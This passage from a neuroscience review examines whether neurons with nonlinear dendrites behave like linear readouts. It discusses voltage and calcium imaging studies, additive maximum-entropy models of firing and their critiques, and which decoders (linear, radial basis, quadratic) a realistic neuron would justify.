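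Wu and colleagues caution that CA2 may be a special case. Its synapses resist many forms of long-term strengthening, and they suggest that a lack of isolated dendritic events could help keep its memories stable. They expect such events to be more frequent in CA1, whose cells change more readily. Voltage imaging results from CA1 are mixed so far. In one set of recordings from mice in virtual reality, fast dendritic spikes almost always began as spikes from the cell body, and two or three electrical compartments accounted for most of the activity. Another group found that isolated dendritic spikes were common. Earlier calcium studies of CA1, which Balind and colleagues review, found that local events were relatively rare but that their frequency varied with novelty, learning, brain state and the part of the dendritic tree. In some cases, local activity came before the cell body began to fire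 at a new location.

### Tasks with changing rules

If dendrites matter most when something changes, tasks with switching rules should be a good place to look for their effects. In the preprint *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined imaging with a task in which mice had to sort stimuli into categories under changing rules. They studied layer 5 cells that project outside the cortex and its neighbouring forebrain structures. They say their work provides a previously missing direct link between dendritic computation and flexible behaviour.

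A linear readout cannot solve a task like this if switching the rule reverses the correct answer for every stimulus, because the answer is then the XOR of the stimulus and the rule, which no weighted sum of the two can produce. If the switch only moves the boundary between two categories, a weighted sum is enough. Suppose the mouse should choose "high" for tones above 10 kilohertz under one rule and above 14 under the other. A linear readout can subtract 4 from the tone's frequency under the second rule and compare the result with 10. Even when a task requires XOR, good performance would not show that one cell computes it, because several point neurons can do so together.

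Interfering with the dendrites gives more direct evidence that the animal uses them. In *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning*, researchers activated inhibitory cells that act on the apical tufts of layer 5 neurons. Mice then had trouble relearning after a rule switch but could still do what they had already learned, so the effect was on learning, as in the hippocampal results. The inhibition also reduced burst firing, so the impairment could come from the loss of bursts or of computation in the tuft.

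In *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*, Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026) imaged both the glutamate arriving at synapses and the calcium in the dendrite in layer 5 tufts while mice licked in response to a cue. Dendritic spikes came with a rise in synaptic activity that lasted hundreds of milliseconds and was highly specific to the dendrite that produced the spike. Different branches of these cells can therefore receive different inputs at the same time, whereas the branches that Wong-Campos and colleagues recorded seem mostly to have received similar ones.

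### What could reconcile the recordings

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing animals in different situations. In familiar surroundings, Noguchi and colleagues found that activity in the dendrites generally matched activity in the cell body, much as Balind and colleagues did in the same area. The two matched less well when the reward or the environment changed. Because Noguchi and colleagues used one method on one type of cell throughout, brain region and technique cannot explain that change, so the animal's behaviour or what it was learning must matter. The mice in the barrel cortex study had no task to learn, but the correlation between distant branches was still lower when they were awake than when they were anaesthetised.

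Cell type and wiring probably matter too. CA3 cells receive many connections from each other, CA2 cells resist change, and layer 2/3 cells in the barrel cortex may share most of their input with their neighbours. Wong-Campos and colleagues note that brain state can affect cell types differently. Isoflurane, a common anaesthetic, decouples activity in the apical dendrites from activity in the cell body in layer 5 cells but not in layer 2/3 cells.

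The studies also measured different things. Wong-Campos and colleagues compared voltages from moment to moment, while the main CA3 results concern where in the environment each part of a cell was active. The voltages in two branches could rise and fall together most of the time, as the whole network becomes more or less active, even if the branches respond most strongly at different locations. A good test of these explanations would be to measure voltage correlations between branches and their spatial preferences in the same cells, in several brain areas, before and after a change of environment.

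### Why neither result shows how inputs add up

The voltages in a neuron's branches can vary independently even if the cell is linear. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 reach branch A, inputs 3 and 4 reach branch B, and the four inputs vary independently. The voltages in the two branches will be uncorrelated. But if each branch only adds its inputs and passes the total to the cell body, the cell still computes a single weighted sum of all four.

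A nonlinear cell could also have branches that always show the same voltage in a recording. The two-branch cell that solved the fruit task produces a dendritic spike on branch A when inputs 1 and 2 are both active, and on branch B when inputs 3 and 4 are. If the upstream neurons happen to fire either all together or not at all during the recording, the two branches will spike at the same moments and be perfectly correlated. The cell could still tell a yellow banana from a yellow strawberry, but the recording would not include the input patterns needed to show this.

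Cazé's model of a compact cell showed that even a cell that has the same voltage throughout is not necessarily a linear readout. Counting dendritic spikes cannot settle whether a cell is a linear readout either. If isolated spikes are rare, the cell cannot often use spiking branches as separate detectors, but its dendrites may still saturate. Saturation produces no spikes to count, and it is enough for some tasks that no linear readout can do.

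Testing for linearity requires measuring the inputs as well as the voltage. The most direct method is the two-site comparison that Polsky and colleagues made in slices. In a living animal, this would have to be done while the cell receives all its other inputs, because they determine whether a branch is in the linear part of its range. The alternative is to fit competing models of how a cell turns its input spikes into voltage at the cell body. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel, in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, did this for a detailed simulation of a CA1 cell, where every input spike is known, but the full set is not known for a real cell in a living animal.

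## How much of a neuron's firing a weighted sum predicts

Nobody can yet record all the inputs to a neuron in a behaving animal, but researchers can record more than a thousand of the cells around it. Christopher Lynn used such recordings to test how well a weighted sum of other cells' activity predicts whether a neuron fires, and found that it predicts most of the activity in two areas of the mouse brain (preprint 2025; *Nature Physics*, May 2026). This is the best evidence that neurons in living animals behave much like linear readouts, even if their dendrites act nonlinearly in slices or simulations.

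### A model with no interactions between inputs

Lynn's method divides a recording into short time bins and marks each cell as active or silent in each bin. One cell is the output, y, and some of the other recorded cells are the inputs, x₁ to xₙ. The model must reproduce how often y is active and how often it is active together with each input, but it contains no information about combinations of inputs.

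Many models would meet these requirements. Lynn used the one with maximum entropy, which leaves as much uncertainty about the output as the measurements allow. Any other choice would build in an assumption that the measurements do not support. Let p be the model's probability that the output cell is active, given a particular pattern of inputs. The uncertainty for that pattern, in bits, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

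This equals 1 when p is ½ and 0 when the outcome is certain. Its slope is log₂((1 − p)/p). The model must maximise the average of h over all patterns while keeping the measured quantities fixed, and there is one such quantity for the output's activity rate and one for each input. At the maximum, the slope for each pattern therefore equals a constant plus a fixed amount for each active input. With the signs reversed, this gives

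log( p / (1 − p) ) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of firing. The equation describes a point neuron with a noisy output, whose probability of firing, p, rises with the weighted sum of its inputs. Predicting "active" whenever p is at least ½ turns the model into a linear readout.

Lynn scored the model by how much of the output cell's entropy it removes. Counting correct predictions would be misleading, because cells are silent most of the time. Safaai and Sabatini (2026) report in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* that the median cell in the hippocampal recording is active in only 1.3% of bins. A model that always predicted silence would be right about that cell 98.7% of the time but would remove none of the cell's entropy.

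The additive model explained more than 90% of the entropy in the mouse hippocampus, 91% in the mouse visual cortex and 62% in the worm *C. elegans*. Lynn had expected three types of dependency to contribute roughly equally, according to Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026).

The model also predicted joint activity that Lynn had not used to fit it. In the hippocampus, it predicted how often an output cell and two of its inputs were all active together, to within experimental error, for all but about 0.15% of such triplets. It failed for about 0.11% of groups made up of an output cell and three inputs.

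Lynn also showed that the model explains 0% of the entropy of a neuron that computes XOR. Suppose the four patterns of two inputs are equally common. The neuron is active in half of all bins, and also in half of the bins in which a given input is on, because the other input is then equally likely to be on or off. Neither input is informative by itself, so both weights are zero and the model always predicts a probability of ½, although the two inputs together determine the output completely. A score above 90% therefore seems to show that the recorded cells are doing nothing like XOR.

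However, the model's inputs may not be the neuron's real inputs. Lynn chose them from the other recorded cells because they predicted the neuron's activity well, without knowing which cells synapse onto it. The model also uses activity from the same time bin as the activity it predicts, so a useful "input" could be upstream of the neuron, downstream of it, or driven by the same source. An input's weight measures how well it predicts the neuron's activity, and this may differ from the strength of any synapse.

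### Total entropy and available information

Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, responds to Lynn by distinguishing two scores. Let S_total be the entropy of the output on its own, S_additive the entropy that remains with the additive model, and S_best the entropy that remains with the best possible model of the same inputs, including any interactions between them. Then

R = (S_total − S_additive) / S_total

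F = (S_total − S_additive) / (S_total − S_best)

R is the share of the total entropy that the additive model explains. F is the share it explains of the available information, which is all the information the chosen inputs carry about the output. A noisy cell that adds its inputs has a low R, because no model can predict the noise, but its F is 100%.

Lynn's figures are values of R. Because S_best cannot be negative, R is never larger than F. An R above 90% therefore means that F is also above 90%, so interactions among the chosen inputs account for less than a tenth of the available information. The worm's R of 62% is harder to interpret because the other 38% could come from interactions, noise, unrecorded cells or activity in earlier time bins.

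Dehghani also calculates how much other variables could explain when R is high. Even if someone recorded the voltage in every branch of the output cell and added it to the model, the recordings could explain at most the entropy that the additive model left unexplained, which is 1 − R of the total. For Lynn's mouse data, that is less than a tenth. This seriously constrains claims that dendrites make cortical neurons hard to predict, but only for the same binned output under the same conditions.

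R also doesn't show how the cell produces its output. In another of Dehghani's examples, a cell tends to be active when its two inputs match and silent when they differ, which is the reverse of XOR. With the interaction strength he uses, the cell follows this rule about 97% of the time, yet an additive model of the two inputs has an R of 0. If the recording also includes a variable that indicates whether the inputs match, the additive model gives that variable a large weight and R rises to 82%. R then approaches 100% as the cell becomes more reliable.

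A brain could easily contain a neighbouring cell that receives the same inputs as the output cell and performs the same computation. A procedure that looks for the most predictive cells would tend to select that neighbour. The weighted sum would then predict the output cell's firing accurately because the neighbour had already computed the same function.

### A neuron that looks additive from a distance

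Dehghani's main example shows how F can depend on the level of detail at which someone observes a cell. A neuron has six independent inputs, each on half the time, and its probability of firing is

P = 0.06 + 0.40(x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆)

Inputs 1 to 3 represent one branch and inputs 4 to 6 another. Each branch's product equals 1 only when all three of its inputs are on, which crudely models a dendritic spike that needs several synapses to be active together. In 49 of the 64 input patterns, neither branch has all its inputs on, and the neuron has a 6% chance of firing. The chance is 46% in the 14 patterns where exactly one branch does, and 86% in the single pattern where both do.

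Together, the six inputs carry 0.157 bits of information about the output, and the additive model captures 55.0% of it. The model captures that much because each input raises the average chance of firing, but it cannot represent the requirement that three inputs be on together.

Now suppose the observer can record only one number per branch, the count of active inputs, capped at 2. A branch with two active inputs then looks the same as one with three, so the observer can no longer tell whether a triplet is complete. Only one in four of the patterns that reach the cap completes the triplet, so the average chance of firing is 6% with neither branch at the cap, 16% with one and 26% with both. Each branch at the cap adds ten percentage points regardless of the other branch's state, so these recordings hide almost all of the sharp interaction within a branch.

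In the coarsest description, the observer records only the average of the two branch values. Dehghani fitted two additive models at each level of description. The first is an ordinary weighted sum, which multiplies each recorded number by a weight. The second is more flexible and gives a separate contribution to each value of a branch (0, 1 or 2) or of the average.

| What the observer records | Available information (bits) | F, weighted sum | F, flexible version | R, flexible version |
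|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six inputs | 0.157 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 13.6% |
| Two branch values | 0.029 | 81.3% | 96.1% | 4.3% |
| Their average | 0.024 | 98.9% | 100% | 3.7% |

The weighted sum does worse than the flexible version on the two branch values because a single weight adds the same amount for a step from 0 to 1 as for a step from 1 to 2, when only the second step changes the chance of firing.

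The neuron follows the same rule in every row, but the weighted sum's share of the available information (F) rises from 55.0% to 98.9% as the available information falls by 85%. Dehghani calls it a "denominator trap" to take a high F as evidence of a simple mechanism without checking how much information is left.

A coarser description doesn't always look more additive. If the observer records 0.6 times one branch value plus 0.4 times the other, each of the nine combinations of branch values still gives a different number. The weighted sum's F is then only 78.4%, because a model with one weight must fit nine different values.

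This example shows that whether a neuron looks additive depends on what is recorded as well as on the cell. The same neuron can look highly interactive to someone recording its synapses and almost perfectly additive to someone recording summary signals. But the example does not account for Lynn's result. Its R never exceeds 14%, while Lynn's is above 90% in mice, and Dehghani says that the example's numbers are not a model of those recordings.

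### When the revealing input patterns are rare

How additive a neuron looks also depends on which input patterns occur. A linear readout can compute OR, which differs from XOR only when both inputs are on. If both inputs are on in only one time bin out of 200, that readout will correctly predict an XOR neuron's output in the other 199.

Safaai and Sabatini simulated a neuron with eight inputs arranged in four pairs. Each pair affected the log-odds of firing when exactly one of its two inputs was on. When both inputs of a pair were on only 0.5% of the time, a weighted sum of the inputs captured 91% of the available information. When all input patterns were equally common, it captured almost none, although the neuron's rule was unchanged.

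With the rare patterns, the additive model also accounted for 99% of the variation in how often the output was active together with two inputs, and 96% with four. A model's success in predicting such triplets can therefore have the same cause as its success in predicting entropy, even though predicting triplets seems to be direct evidence against interactions.

Sparse activity makes this kind of error more likely. Let pᵢ be how often input i is active, and write δᵢ = xᵢ − pᵢ for its deviation from that average. The interaction between inputs i and j is then δᵢδⱼ, and its covariance with input i alone is

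Cov(δᵢδⱼ, δᵢ) = (1 − 2pᵢ) · Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A weight on input i cannot stand in for its interaction with another input if the two are uncorrelated or if input i is active half the time. The effect of their correlation is scaled by 1 − 2pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of time input i is active. This factor is about 0.97 for the median hippocampal cell, so almost all of the correlation between two inputs helps a weighted sum imitate their interaction. Most pairs of cells in the recording are only weakly correlated, but a model built from cells that predict the same output may well include more strongly correlated pairs.

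Safaai and Sabatini looked for the effect in the hippocampal data that Lynn released, which cover 1,485 cells and 70,338 time bins. They took one output cell and three input cells at a time and estimated the output cell's chance of firing for each of the eight input patterns. They kept only combinations in which every pattern occurred often enough, which left 776 tables of firing probabilities. They then held those probabilities fixed and changed only how much each pattern counted.

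The additive model captured a median of 75% of the available information when the patterns were weighted by how often they occurred, 68% when each input kept its own activity rate but the correlations between inputs were removed, and 46% when all eight patterns were weighted equally. Of the 674 tables in which it captured at least half the information under the first weighting, 324 fell below half under equal weighting. None of the 13,480 tables simulated from additive neurons with the same amount of data showed such a drop, so sampling noise cannot explain it.

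They also ran a test for interactions that does not depend on how common the patterns are. In an additive model, switching on input i changes the log-odds of firing by the same amount whether input j is on or off. In 673 of the 674 tables, the change differed between the two cases by more than noise would normally produce in an additive neuron.

This is good evidence that a high additive score can coexist with strong interactions in real data, but not of how common such interactions are. Safaai and Sabatini chose inputs that were often active together with the output, where they expected the effect to be large. When they dropped that criterion, 259 of the 350 tables with a good additive fit still fell below half under equal weighting, but those tables also came from a selected set of active cells. In the visual cortex, the drop was smaller, from 60% to 51% for responses to natural images,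 but that comparison used two inputs at a time, which leaves fewer interactions to find.

Equal weighting is also artificial, since the hippocampus never produces all eight patterns equally often. An interaction between recorded cells need not occur in the output cell's dendrites. Suppose the output cell is a linear readout, and an unrecorded cell that excites it fires only when inputs i and j are both active. The table for i and j would still show an interaction.

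### Simulated cells with known inputs

In a simulation, researchers know every input spike, so they can compare a weighted sum of the inputs with the cell's response. *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* did this for a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell from mouse visual cortex, adjusting the input until the dendritic voltages resembled those that Smith and colleagues had recorded in living mice. The simulated cell had more than 600 excitatory synapses. Synapses that tended to be active together were close together on the dendrites, which should help trigger NMDA spikes.

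The study removed the cell's spike-generating mechanism and predicted the voltage at the cell body. The simplest model assigns each input spike a brief response with a fixed shape and adds up these responses. A more complex version passes the total through one S-shaped curve for the whole cell. Since that curve always rises, comparing its output with a threshold is still a linear readout of recent input.

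Both versions explained about 90% of the variance in voltage. A model with 23 subunits in six layers, each with its own nonlinearity, raised this only to 91.5%. Across inputs of varying strength, synchrony and clustering, the weighted sum always explained at least 80%, and extra layers never added more than two percentage points. Subunits helped more in a simulated CA1 cell, where five of them raised the figure from above 90% to above 95%.

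NMDA receptors and the other voltage-dependent channels in the dendrites made each excitatory input's effect on the cell body larger and longer. In these conditions the channels mostly changed the weights and time course of the sum, so a cell can depend heavily on active dendrites and still be close to a linear readout.

The study also suggests caution in interpreting experiments in slices. It compared three model cells with different ratios of NMDA to AMPA receptors. With the kind of brief stimulation common in slices, one cell responded more than additively, one almost additively and one less than additively. With lifelike input, all three had nearly the same response.

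Part of the good fit may come from the design of the input. Synapses in the same cluster switched together between a low and a high firing rate. If a branch receives only two levels of input, a single weight can reproduce its response however nonlinear the branch is, because a straight line passes through any two points. The simulated rates also fluctuated around each level, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

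A model can also explain most of the variance in a neuron's voltage while missing the events that matter most for firing. Kim and colleagues simulated a CA1 cell in an animal running around a circular track, with 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs. A simple two-layer model explained 96% of the variance in voltage at the cell body. Its largest errors came when the voltage was close to the firing threshold, where it failed to reproduce spikelets, the small bumps that dendritic sodium spikes cause at the cell body.

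Spikelets contribute little to the variance because they are small and brief. But when the voltage is near the threshold, a small bump can determine whether and when the cell fires. Kim and colleagues predicted the timing of the cell's spikes much better from a voltage trace that included the effects of dendritic sodium channels than from one without them. A score based on the AUC, the measure used to judge deep-network copies of neurons, did not show this difference, because most time bins contain no spike.

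To study the two contributions separately, they ran the simulation with and without dendritic sodium channels and subtracted one voltage from the other:

- **Without dendritic sodium channels**, models explained at least 96% of the variance. A single subunit for the whole cell did almost as well as several.
- **The contribution of the sodium channels** was much harder to predict, and even the best models explained less than 70%. They needed several subunits that matched the clusters of synapses. Each subunit also needed a memory of its recent state, so that it could produce a brief spike and then stop responding even if its input continued. Adding this memory more than doubled the variance explained.

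Kim and colleagues conclude that the same inputs pass through two architectures in parallel, one slow and global, the other fast and local. Their model of the cell's output adds the two together. On this account, the weighted sum describes most of the voltage well, while local dendritic events strongly influence when the cell fires. The result held when they varied channel strength and input clustering, but it depends on a simulated cell and on assumptions about where its inputs arrive.

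### Predicting a neuron and identifying its computation

Good additive fits support the weak reading of the argument for linear decoders, which is that a downstream neuron can compute a weighted sum. The fits in mice and in the simulations also show that a weighted sum can approximate much of what neurons do with the activity they usually receive. If a linear decoder recovers a variable from such activity, it is reasonable to expect that a neuron with suitable connections could too.

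The strong reading, that a neuron can compute nothing more than a weighted sum, is a claim about any possible input, so a fit to ordinary activity provides little evidence about it. For example, the fruit-detecting cell with two spiking branches stays silent for a yellow strawberry or a red banana, but an animal living among ordinary fruit may never see either. In a recording from that animal, the cell would fire whenever a colour appeared with its usual shape, and a weighted sum with all four weights at 1 and a threshold of 2 would predict its firing perfectly. The prediction would be wrong the first time the animal saw a yellow strawberry, because the sum would reach 2 but the cell would stay silent.

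An experimenter could look for this difference by recording the cell while presenting unusual combinations. Dehghani suggests more direct interventions, such as inhibiting a single branch or changing which inputs cluster together, then checking whether the additive model still predicts the cell's output. If it doesn't, the cell does something that the weighted sum missed. Accurate predictions would show that the additive description holds over a wider range of conditions, though a different mechanism could still produce the same output.

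## Which decoders a realistic neuron justifies

Readout plausibility ties the choice of decoder to what a downstream neuron can do, so a more realistic neuron should change that choice. The cell studies point towards several decoders, and the evidence gets weaker as the decoder gets more powerful:

| Finding | Decoder it would support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums predict most ordinary firing | Linear | Recordings from mice, simulated cells |
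| Branches spike or saturate | Nonlinear functions of small groups of inputs, added together | Slices of rat cortex, simulated cells |
| Some human dendritic spikes shrink as input grows | One that accepts only a middle range of sums | Human slices for the shrinking, simulations for XOR |
| A trained cell model computes 10-bit parity | A much more flexible one | One simulated rat cell |

A successful linear decoder still suggests that a downstream neuron could recover the same variable, but the neuron might also succeed where a linear decoder fails. Researchers could respond by testing more flexible decoders that a neuron could implement, or by treating the dendritic branch, rather than the whole neuron, as the readout unit. They could also defend linear decoders for reasons unrelated to neurons, or give up on a single standard.

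### Radial basis decoders

Kriegeskorte and Douglas already count radial basis functions among the operations a single neuron can implement. A radial basis decoder stores some preferred patterns c₁, c₂, … and computes

output = Σⱼ wⱼ exp( −|x − cⱼ|² / 2σ² )

Here x is the recorded pattern, |x − cⱼ| is its distance from preferred pattern j, and σ sets how quickly the response falls with distance. Each term is a bump centred on one preferred pattern, and the weight wⱼ sets the bump's height. The decoder outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold.

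Two bumps are enough for XOR if they are centered at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with both weights at 1 and 2σ² = 1. When one light is on, the pattern is at the center of one bump and at a distance of √2 from the other, so the output is 1 + e⁻², or about 1.14. When neither or both are on, the pattern is at a distance of 1 from each bump's center, so the output is 2e⁻¹, or about 0.74. A threshold of 1 separates the two cases.

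A single bump centered on c, followed by a threshold, is only a linear readout when every input is 0 or 1. In that case xᵢ² = xᵢ, so the squared distance from c equals the weighted sum Σᵢ(1 − 2cᵢ)xᵢ plus a constant. With graded inputs, a bump can do more than a linear readout. For example, it can make a cell respond when its input fires at about 15 spikes per second but not at 5 or 25.

In *Sigma-Pi Learning*, Mel and Koch suggested how a pyramidal cell could build such bumps. In their model, each upstream cell responds most to one value of one variable, such as a joint angle. Each cluster of neighbouring synapses multiplies its inputs, and the cell body adds the products. Multiplying bell-shaped curves for different variables gives a bump around one combination of values, because exp(−a²) · exp(−b²) = exp(−(a² + b²)). Mel and Koch thought a local threshold was more likely than true multiplication.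 A cluster would then respond only when all its inputs were active, much like the spiking branches in the fruit task.

The bumps in Mel and Koch's mechanism are centred on combinations of stimulus values. A decoder fitted to recordings has bumps centred on activity patterns across every recorded cell, and computing these is a different and more demanding operation. The mechanism therefore supports decoders that combine a few tuned inputs at a time, but not every radial basis decoder an experimenter might fit.

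### Quadratic decoders

Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust (2016), in *Neural Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, developed a decoder that uses products of pairs of cells' activities as well as the activities themselves. They showed that it can be written as

f(r) = Σₖ λₖ (eₖ·r)² + m·r + b

where r is the list of responses and each eₖ·r is a weighted sum of them. The decoder squares several weighted sums, adds up the squares with weights λₖ, and adds an ordinary linear readout, m·r + b. The sign of the result gives the answer. This resembles a two-layer neuron whose branches square their total input.

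Squaring helps when two classes produce the same average activity but differ in how much that activity varies. Suppose a monkey is looking for one of two pictures, A or B, and has to report whether the picture it sees is the target. One cell's activity is 1 above its average when the monkey sees A and 1 below when it sees B. Another cell's activity depends in the same way on which picture is the target. The two deviations add up to 2 or −2 on matching trials and to 0 on non-matching trials. The sum averages 0 for both kinds of trial, and no weighted sum of the two cells' activity can separate them, but the square of the sum is 4 for matches and 0 for non-matches.

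Pagan and colleagues recorded from 164 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) and 164 in the perirhinal cortex, which receives input from IT, while monkeys did a version of this task with four pictures. The two areas carried about the same total information about whether the picture was a match, but more of it was linearly separable in the perirhinal cortex. The quadratic decoder did significantly better than a linear one when applied to IT. It did about as well as a linear decoder applied to the perirhinal cortex, and nearly as well as a more general nonlinear decoder applied to IT. A linear decoder would therefore have understated how much the next area could extract from IT.

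Performance depended on the particular weighted sums. When Pagan and colleagues replaced them with up to 1,000 random ones, each with its own fitted nonlinearity, the decoder barely outperformed the linear one. The quadratic decoder also reproduced a drop in signals about which picture was on the screen, although they had not fitted it to that drop.

But this is better evidence about a cortical area than about a single cell. Pagan and colleagues call the decoder's units "meta-neurons", each standing for something like a pool of real neurons, and consider the decoder's complexity suitable for one stage of processing. A single cell doing the same job would need a branch for each squared sum. Each branch would need input from all 164 neurons and would have to respond equally to positive and negative totals, which none of the dendrites in the cell studies did.

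The decoder also generalised poorly to combinations of picture and target it had not been trained on. Pagan and colleagues suspect that 16 combinations were too few to learn from. For now, the result shows that IT contains the information for those combinations, but it is weaker evidence that IT has a general format for matches.

### The branch as the reader

Linear decoding could also be justified for a single dendritic branch. In the two-layer model, each branch computes a weighted sum of its own inputs before applying its nonlinearity. If the branch is the readout, information is explicit when a weighted sum of the inputs to one branch can extract it.

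A cell with 10,000 synapses on 100 branches has about 100 per branch. An experimenter would therefore have to fit linear decoders to small groups of cells instead of the whole recording, which is a much stricter standard than the usual one.

Nobody knows which recorded cells contact the same dendritic branch. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten cells from 200, so an experimenter who searched them for the best group would probably find one that worked by chance. Imaging the synaptic input to single dendrites, as Gable and colleagues did, could eventually narrow the choice.

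The branch is also the wrong reader for many questions, because only the cell's spikes reach other neurons. In the fruit task, neither branch can distinguish fruit of normal colour from fruit of abnormal colour, but the cell can, because it combines the two branches' outputs. Predicting the cell's output therefore requires adding up the branches' outputs, as in the two-layer neuron. The branch may be a better reader in studies of learning, since local events can change synapses without making the cell fire.

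### What linear decoders can do and neurons cannot

Discussions of dendrites mostly concern the information that linear decoders miss, but linear decoders also extract information that a real neuron could not. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond linear regression* that these decoders can have both faults at once.

As Baker and colleagues noted, real connections are sparse, so a downstream neuron may not receive all the signals a decoder uses. The problem is worst when the recordings cover the whole brain, as with scalp electrodes. No brain region receives all those signals, so only the experimenter can read them out together.

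A decoder can also give any cell a positive or negative weight. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a case in which this matters. One signal is s + e, where s is the variable of interest and e is noise, and a second signal is just e. The second contains no information about s, but a decoder can subtract it from the first and recover s perfectly. If both signals came from excitatory cells, a downstream neuron could not make this subtraction without an inhibitory neuron in between.

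The experimenter also has an advantage in fitting the weights. A standard linear decoder sets them to

m = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average patterns for the two classes and Σ is the table of covariances between all pairs of cells. Calculating this requires labelled trials and every cell's correlation with every other, and no single synapse has access to that.

Nonlinear decoders face a similar problem, and Pagan and colleagues propose a partial solution for their own decoder. Under their rule, a synapse strengthens when its input and the cell are active together on a matching trial, and weakens when this happens on a non-matching trial. The brain could infer the trial type from the animal's choice and whether a reward followed. In simulations based on the recordings, the rule performed as well as the directly calculated decoder after about 1,000 trials. It is guaranteed to find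 the right weighted sums only in a special case, but it shows that local learning could produce a nonlinear readout.

A decoder meant to represent a neuron should therefore have limits on its connections and their signs, even if it is linear. Ivanova and colleagues suggest restricting it to a few neurons. This is feasible with single-cell recordings but may be impossible with MRI, because each MRI measurement combines the activity of many neurons.

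### Populations as readers

A signal from one brain area usually reaches many cells in the next, which pass it on to others, so one view is that the limits of a single neuron matter little. Pohl and colleagues are sceptical of deciding in advance that explicit representations must be linearly decodable. They point out that single neurons compute nonlinear functions, that populations can do more, and that the brain as a whole is a deep network. They think researchers have to find out by experiment how complex the brain's codes are.

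In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) attempted such an experiment. Two monkeys saw a striped pattern on each trial and had to decide whether its orientation came from a narrow or a wide range. The best strategy is to measure how far the orientation is from the middle of the range, square the difference, and compare the result with a threshold. Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) carry orientation in a linear form, so a good readout of them for this task would be quadratic.

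Yang and colleagues then asked whether the quadratic signals in V1 predicted the monkeys' choices. For an animal that uses its information optimally, theory predicts that

correlation with choice = d′ₖ / d′

where d′ₖ measures how well signal k alone distinguishes the two categories, and d′ measures how well the animal does. More informative signals should therefore be more closely related to the choice. The signals included each cell's response, its square and the products of pairs of responses. Before calculating the squares and products, Yang and colleagues removed the part of each response that the best linear estimate could predict.

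The measured correlations rose with the predicted ones in both animals. The slope of this relationship estimates how efficiently the brain uses the information, with 1 being optimal. It was 0.96 in one monkey and 0.75 in the other.

This is good evidence that the brain as a whole reads such information nonlinearly, but it doesn't show where it does so. Yang and colleagues found that the result depended on the orientation changing from trial to trial. The relationship remained when they mixed responses from trials with nearly the same orientation, but for the squares and products it almost disappeared when they mixed responses from trials with different orientations but the same category and choice. The orientation of the stripes drove both V1 and the monkey's decision, so any area that carried orientation might have shown a similar pattern. They also warn that feedback from later areas could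 make a suboptimal readout look optimal.

The electrodes also sampled only some of V1's cells, so part of the information that seemed to require a nonlinear decoder in the recording could be linearly decodable from the whole area.

Even if the nonlinear step happens in a later area, several point neurons there could perform it together. The experiment's challenge to linear decoders therefore doesn't depend on dendrites. But a population is a useful standard only if researchers limit how much processing it may do. If the decoder can include everything downstream of the retina, object identity already counts as explicit in the eye. Pagan and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the decoder to one cortical area, but that means giving up the idea that explicit information is what the next neuron can extract by itself.

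### Why a wider class does not make everything decodable

Allowing nonlinear decoders need not remove the distinction between the retina and IT. The distinction would disappear if a decoder could compute any function, but a neuron with nonlinear dendrites is far less flexible than that.

Mel and Koch give an example of how quickly a cell runs out of synapses. If a task depends on three variables and 100 inputs represent each one, there are a million (100³) possible clusters with one input for each variable. A cell with 5,000 synapses has room for at most about 1,700 of these clusters, and 100 such cells have room for only about 166,000.

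A similar count applies to the two-layer neuron. Suppose it has 10,000 synapses and all its branches share one fixed response curve. If each synapse can come from any of 20 inputs, sit on any of 100 branches and have any of 10 strengths, there are 20,000 options per synapse. That allows at most 20,000 to the power of 10,000 different cells, which is less than 2 to the power of 143,000. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of 20 inputs, so the neuron can compute only a tiny fraction of them.

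Most of those functions are arbitrary and useless to a brain, so the count doesn't show that any particular useful function is out of reach. That depends on the details of the class. For instance, a two-layer neuron with only excitatory inputs and rising responses cannot compute XOR. A quadratic decoder can treat a black cat and its photographic negative alike, because reversing the sign of every pixel (measured from mid-grey) leaves the products of pixel pairs unchanged. But Yang and colleagues note that in tasks like object recognition, changes in irrelevant properties leave most of the relevant information in statistics more complex than these products.

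Testing on new examples provides further protection, because a flexible decoder that has only memorised its training patterns will fail.

### Reasons for linear decoders that do not depend on neurons

Researchers have good reasons to use linear decoders even without claiming that neurons are linear. A linear decoder that works on new data shows that the information is present, whatever the next neuron does. Pohl and colleagues explain that any decoder's performance gives a lower bound on the information in the recording, because a better decoder might find more. Linear decoding is therefore a conservative test for the presence of information, but it is less suitable for comparing areas, since an area with a lower score may hold more of its information in a form that the decoder misses.

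Linear decoders also need less data because they have fewer weights to fit. With 164 neurons, a linear decoder has 164 weights and a threshold. A full quadratic decoder has almost 13,700 weights, because it needs one for each neuron's activity, one for the square of each neuron's activity and one for each pair of neurons. Ivanova and colleagues say that larger datasets have made the amount of data less of a constraint, although studies that used MRI to predict people's traits have produced conflicting results on whether nonlinear models do better.

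A linear result is also easy to interpret. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that a simpler decoder is sensitive to fewer formats, so its success reveals more about the format. If a linear decoder separates cats from dogs almost perfectly, including animals it was not trained on, a flat boundary divides the two groups of response patterns. Accuracy only somewhat above chance supports a weaker claim, because the errors could come from noisy measurements or from patterns that no flat boundary can separate.

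The same restriction prevents a decoder from doing the computation the researcher wants to find in the brain. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of comparing an early and a late layer of an artificial network by how well each predicts activity in IT. A powerful nonlinear model could turn the early layer's features into the late layer's and erase the difference between them.

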